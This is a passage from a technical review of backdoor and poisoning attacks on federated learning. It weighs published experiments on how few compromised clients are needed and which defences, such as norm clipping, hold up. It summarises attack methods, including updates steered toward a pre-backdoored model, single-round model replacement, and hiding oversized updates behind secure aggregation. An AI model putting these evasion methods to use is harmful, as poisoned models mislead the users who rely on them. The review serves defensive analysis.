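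In the Southwest test, an attacker fraction of 0.5 percent meant one client out of 200, and the server selected ten clients per round. The backdoor took longer to enter the model with fewer attackers, but it still did if training continued long enough. It weakened when the researchers gave half of the Southwest pictures, correctly labeled, to honest clients, but it remained fairly strong.

Wang and colleagues also tried several defences, with one attacker in every tenth round, or 1 percent of all updates for cohorts of ten. Carefully tuned model poisoning got past all the defences they tested, including a limit on update size. Data poisoning failed against Krum and Multi-Krum in the image test but worked against the size limit. These results can't be assumed to hold at 0.01 percent, where a cohort of ten would contain an attacker only once in 1,000 rounds.

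Later work has continued to assume few attackers. *DOPA* (2025), for example, uses a single client for its backdoor attack, on the grounds that a realistic attacker controls few clients and has few opportunities to take part. But one client can still be a large fraction of a simulated population.

### A recent test at 0.1 percent

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks with 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent of clients compromised. The experiments used tweets divided among 5,600 clients and handwriting from 3,400 clients. The server selected 1 percent of clients per round, or about 56 and 34 respectively.

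The attacker first trains a complete model with a backdoor and gives it to all the compromised clients. Whenever the server selects a compromised client, that client sends an update that points from the current model towards the backdoored one. Updates from honest clients with very different data partly cancel each other out, while those from compromised clients all point towards the same model.

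Lai and colleagues derive a minimum for the share of attackers that this requires:

(2 − s) / (a + b + 2 − s)

Here s is the square of the average angle between an honest update and the attackers' direction, plus the variance of that angle, with angles in radians. Each attacker multiplies its update by a random number between a and b, which are 0.9 and 1 in the tests. If every angle were 60 degrees, the minimum fraction would be 32 percent, and it falls to 0.1 percent only at about 81 degrees. The formula approximates the cosine, and with the exact cosine that second angle would be almost 90 degrees. So a tiny fraction is enough only if honest updates hardly oppose the attack.

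The reported attack success rate is 74.65 percent with 0.1 percent of clients compromised and 86.12 percent with 0.5 percent. Both figures are averages across data sets and defences, but they cover only the quarter of honest clients that the attack affected most.

The success metric also inflates the figures. Lai and colleagues count every test input that the model puts in the attacker's target class, including inputs that belong there. If half of the tweets are in the target class, a clean model scores about 50 percent. A client whose tweets are nearly all in that class scores close to 100 percent without any backdoor, and is likely to rank among the most affected clients. This could help explain why two older attacks in the same paper did only slightly better with 1 percent of clients compromised than with 0.1 percent.

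The handwriting test is less vulnerable to this problem because it has many more classes. With 0.1 percent of clients compromised, some combinations of plain averaging with a limit on update size or with differential privacy cut the attack's success rate to 4.55 percent, even among the most affected quarter. They also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 23.83 percent.

The number of attackers in the handwriting test is also uncertain. Lai and colleagues report seven compromised clients at 0.5 percent, but 0.5 percent of 3,400 clients is 17, and seven would be 0.2 percent.

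Their attack is model poisoning, so even its lowest fraction of compromised clients is ten times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. The evidence is more convincing at 1 percent, where the average success rate over all clients in the handwriting test was 91.25 percent without a defence.

### Backdoors under the same conditions

Backdoor papers differ in how often attackers take part, whether the attackers share data and how the researchers measure success. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a common test system and ran several published attacks on it. The server selected attackers at random, and each attacker had different data.

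These results are based on the assumption that 10 percent of clients were compromised, so they do not directly test small fractions. A backdoor that fails at 10 percent is unlikely to succeed at 0.1 percent, but one that succeeds at 10 percent may fail at 0.1 percent.

The image tests used 100 clients with 10 per round, and the handwriting tests used 3,550 clients with 30 per round. The table shows success rates in percent over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Norm clipping is another name for norm bounding.

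| Attack | Images, plain averaging | Images, norm clipping | Handwriting, plain averaging | Handwriting, norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up updates in a single round | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Fixed pattern | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
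| Generated pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

The split-pattern attack, in which each attacker teaches the model one part of a pattern and the parts together trigger the backdoor, weakened the most. The original experiments assumed that the server would select the attackers at the same time. When Dao and colleagues dropped this assumption, the attack did worse than a simple fixed pattern and failed completely on handwriting. Random selection would be an even greater obstacle at small fractions, since two attackers would rarely be in the same cohort.

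A3FL had benefited from an error in its original code, which allowed pixel values from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Correcting the error made the attack significantly less effective, though it still did well on images. The effectiveness of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two techniques for making backdoors last longer, depended on whether the attackers trained on the same data.

IBA was the most successful attack, but poisoning accounts for only part of its success. On the photographs, its success rate was as high as 60 percent before any attacker had sent a poisoned update, because the trigger pattern could already fool the clean model. An attacker could have reached that rate without compromising any clients.

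The attack in the first row of the table matters most for very small fractions because it is the only one that needs just one round. It resembles the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. On images, it was almost perfect against plain averaging but failed against norm clipping. Without a defence, model replacement also worked on the Reddit posts, where its success rate stayed above 95 percent and barely fell in the 200 rounds after the attack stopped.

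### What a limit on update size changes

Limiting update size ties an attacker's influence to the compromised fraction. Suppose the server shrinks any update larger than C to size C and weights all updates equally. If a fraction M of the cohort is malicious, the attackers can move the average by at most M × C in that round. A larger cohort contains more attackers but gives each one less weight, so only the fraction matters on average.

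Over 3,000 rounds, attackers with 0.01 percent of the clients could move the model by a total of 0.3 × C, even if every malicious update pointed the same way. That is less than a third of one full-sized update. With 1 percent, the total would be 30 × C, and with 20 percent, 600 × C. (These totals assume that the server adds the average to the model without scaling it up.)

With a limit on update size, a small fraction of compromised clients can do only small harm through untargeted attacks. Their combined effect on the model is tiny, and honest clients counteract it in every round. Tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues support this for fractions up to about 1 percent. Without the limit, even a small fraction can do great harm through model poisoning, because a single update can undo all the training before it.

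The server has to enforce the limit itself. In the Gboard version described earlier, the phone shrinks its own update. A model poisoner could skip that step, and secure aggregation would hide the oversized update from the server.

The harm from backdoors depends less closely on the fraction of compromised clients. Honest clients' updates do little to counteract a backdoor, so even a small malicious contribution may be enough. The experiments suggest that backdoors are plausible at 0.5 to 1 percent, even against some defences. At 0.1 percent the evidence is mixed, and the striking result at 0.01 percent comes from an attack that relies on unlimited updates. None of these experiments tests a backdoor at 0.01 percent with an enforced limit on updates and cohorts of thousands, the most relevant case for a large keyboard app.
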